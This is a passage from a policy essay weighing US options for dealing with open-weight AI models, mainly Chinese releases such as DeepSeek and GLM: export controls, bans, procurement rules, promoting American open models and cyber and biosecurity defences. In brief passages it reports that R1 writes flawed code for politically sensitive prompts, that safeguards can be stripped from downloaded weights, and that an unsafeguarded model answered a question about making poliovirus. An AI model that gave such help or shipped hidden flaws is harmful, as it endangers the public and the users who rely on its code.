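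Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what it can receive from the United States but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. An American cloud company can also run a published Chinese model for its own customers without sending the developer anything. BIS listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and American companies were free to use it.

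Supporters of a listing could reply that its purpose is to slow development of the next model. It might, but Chinese companies already need licences for the most advanced chips. Any further effect would come mainly from restricting access to less advanced equipment and American software, and from suppliers or banks avoiding listed companies.

Congress can more easily control what the government itself uses. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a defence act required DeepSeek to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Seven senators have also asked the Commerce Department to look into Chinese open models.

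The risks depend on how an agency uses DeepSeek. Its app sends users' prompts to servers in China, but someone who runs the weights on an isolated computer sends DeepSeek nothing. The model can still write bad code when run this way. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to China's government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that DeepSeek had intended this, but the finding is a good reason to keep the model away from military software. A procurement ban does not cover private or foreign users.

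### A general ban

A general ban would also stop private American users from using the models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The administration had not imposed one by mid-October.

The Commerce Department could try to ban Chinese models under its powers over communications technology from foreign adversaries. It used those powers in 2024 against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. The powers come from a sanctions law that exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption.

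Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law, as it did against TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because of the data the app collected on Americans. A model running on a private computer need not send data to anyone, so the government would have to justify a ban on other grounds, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness for cyberattacks.

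MacCarthy opposes banning all open models but would ban those that fail a safety test. He argues that a US ban could cover the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them, and that this would drive dangerous models underground. He also quotes the standard reply, from AI reporter Tony Peng, that only legitimate American users would lose access, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. A ban could well stop a careless amateur or a criminal who relies on an American cloud service, but it would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service with its own chips.

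In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies signed a letter against a ban, and OpenAI added its name days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Many of the signatories sell chips for open models, host them or publish their own. Even so, the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that the developer cannot control the weights after release.

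### What the Hugging Face break-in says about a ban

The July break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence of what defenders would lose. The company turned to GLM-5.2 because the attackers' real commands and malicious code in its requests triggered safeguards at the leading American services.

AI agents based on GLM-5.2 reconstructed the timeline of the attack, identified the login credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. The company ran the model on its own hardware, which also kept its sensitive data in-house.

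Without GLM-5.2, the company might have spent those extra days unsure which credentials to replace. This is Hugging Face's own account of one incident, and its business depends on open models, but it is plausible. The loss would also depend on the alternatives. An American open model of similar quality could have done the work, and Meta has offered Muse Spark Open since October. Closed-model developers could also give vetted investigators access with fewer safeguards. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already give top security firms special access to search for software flaws.

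Attackers will soon be able to download models with similar abilities. The OpenAI models behind the break-in included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, counting from July, an open model with Sol's hacking skills should appear between November 2026 and February 2027. One that matches the unreleased model would probably take longer. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for its test, and anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

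An American ban would barely change those dates if the model came from China, but it would keep the model from law-abiding defenders just when attackers got it. Uren opposes an outright ban for similar reasons, though he expects that concerns in both governments will end the frequent release of highly capable open models.

A ban would be more effective if China also stopped dangerous releases. MacCarthy wants the two governments to cooperate on this, starting with safety talks that were due to begin in September. He argues that Washington would have more leverage if it made safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States. China has its own reason to cooperate, since attackers could use a Chinese model against Chinese networks.

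### Controls on chips, services and expert help

Khawam would apply export controls at chokepoints that remain after developers lose control of their weights. The November rule on overseas data centres does this by limiting the chips available to train the next Chinese model. American law also restricts some expert help. Since 2021 Americans have needed a licence to support military intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries, even if the support involves only public software. An American engineer could break the law by adapting Muse Spark Open for Chinese military intelligence, although anyone may export the weights.

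The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues in *You Can't Export Control the Future* that the debate overstates the long-term importance of chips and neglects cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the ICLE-linked blog Truth on the Market, argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

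In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later. The rule would have given the government useful records, but it would also have meant more paperwork and less privacy for customers.

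Someone with eight suitable chips could run a large model without using any such service. But a group that wanted to attack thousands of companies at once would need many copies of the model, and therefore much more computing power. Controls on chips and cloud services can limit the scale of misuse even when they cannot prevent access. The chip rule is in force, but the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer powers over rented computing, was still in a Senate committee as of June.

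### Competing with American open models

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages American companies to release open models. The plan leaves the decision to developers and proposes easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It argues that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The policy needs little new legal authority because it doesn't restrict anyone.

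Sharma compares China's free models with Huawei's expansion in telecoms. A company that gives away its model weights can sell the technology used with them and make customers dependent on that technology. A good American open model would give customers an alternative. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hamper American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. That seems exaggerated, since the strongest American models are closed, but it is a fair warning about losing customers who want to run models themselves.

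Adversaries can use American open models too, as the Chinese army researchers who built ChatBIT did. The developer of an open model cannot monitor such uses (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2024). Releasing an American model adds little danger if an equally good Chinese model is already available, but releasing a better one gives every adversary the extra capability. The United States could therefore match the best Chinese open models with little added risk, but would take a greater risk by trying to stay well ahead of them.

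Some critics also call open weights "inherently decelerationist", meaning they discourage investment in better models. Truth on the Market replies that these critics misunderstand how markets create value. Meta's strategy suggests that a company can release open weights and still invest in better models, since it released Muse Spark Open and kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. It is unclear whether smaller American developers can afford to give away models that are expensive to train.

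China's draft export rules could increase demand for American open models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's approach and considers what it means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The draft still offers automatic licences for open releases, so Beijing has not yet cut them off.

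Open weights give a country only part of that independence. If Beijing stopped releases, a Brazilian hospital that ran Kimi K3 could keep using its copy but would have to look elsewhere for improvements. Users of an American model would face the same problem if Washington restricted new releases. The sudden loss of Fable in June gave foreign customers reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Preparing for copies that remain

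*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends technical safeguards and better preparation across society, since developers cannot recall open weights. Trump's June order includes some preparation for cyberattacks. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Companies would take part voluntarily. The order also calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

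Early access helps only if people install the repairs. Suppose that a closed model finds a set of flaws, and that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still vulnerable is:

share = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h*, the time it takes to fix half of the vulnerable systems, is two months, attackers who get an equally good open model four months later will find 25% of the systems still vulnerable, and after seven months they will find 9%. If *h* is six months, those shares are 63% and 45%. Small hospitals and utilities with few technical staff are likely to be among the slowest to fix their systems.

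AI can also find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. Uren's newsletter reported in July that the Linux kernel project had disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably found with AI tools. Administrators then have to work out which fixes are urgent, while attackers can study the same announcements.

Software repairs don't help against biological attacks. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. That doesn't show that the instructions would work, and anyone who tried them would still need laboratory skills and materials. The AI Action Plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Such screening can work even if the model is public, although it would also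 need to cover private buyers and foreign suppliers.

The table compares the likely effects of each option on access to strong open-weight models.

| Option | Prevention | Delay | Added cost | Knowledge of who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None | None without power to act | None | Shows what models can do, but not who has them |
| Licensing publication | Only for unreleased American models with no foreign equal | Until a foreign developer publishes an equal | Small if foreign models are nearly as good | Records of developers, but not of later copies |
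| Voluntary tests before release | Only if the developer decides not to publish | Perhaps a few weeks | Small | Early information about abilities |
| Entity List | None for published weights | Possibly slows the next model | Higher for the listed developer | Little |
| Procurement ban | On government systems only | None elsewhere | Higher for agencies that need a replacement | Shows which agencies used the model |
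| General American ban | Some casual users | Short for determined users | High for lawful users and defenders | Worse if use moves underground |
| Controls on chips, services and help | Some large-scale misuse | Slower training of new models | Higher for large users | Good where suppliers keep records |
| American open models | None | None | Lower for everyone | Little |
| Stronger defences | None for the model, but fewer successful attacks | None | Higher for attackers | Better information about attacks |
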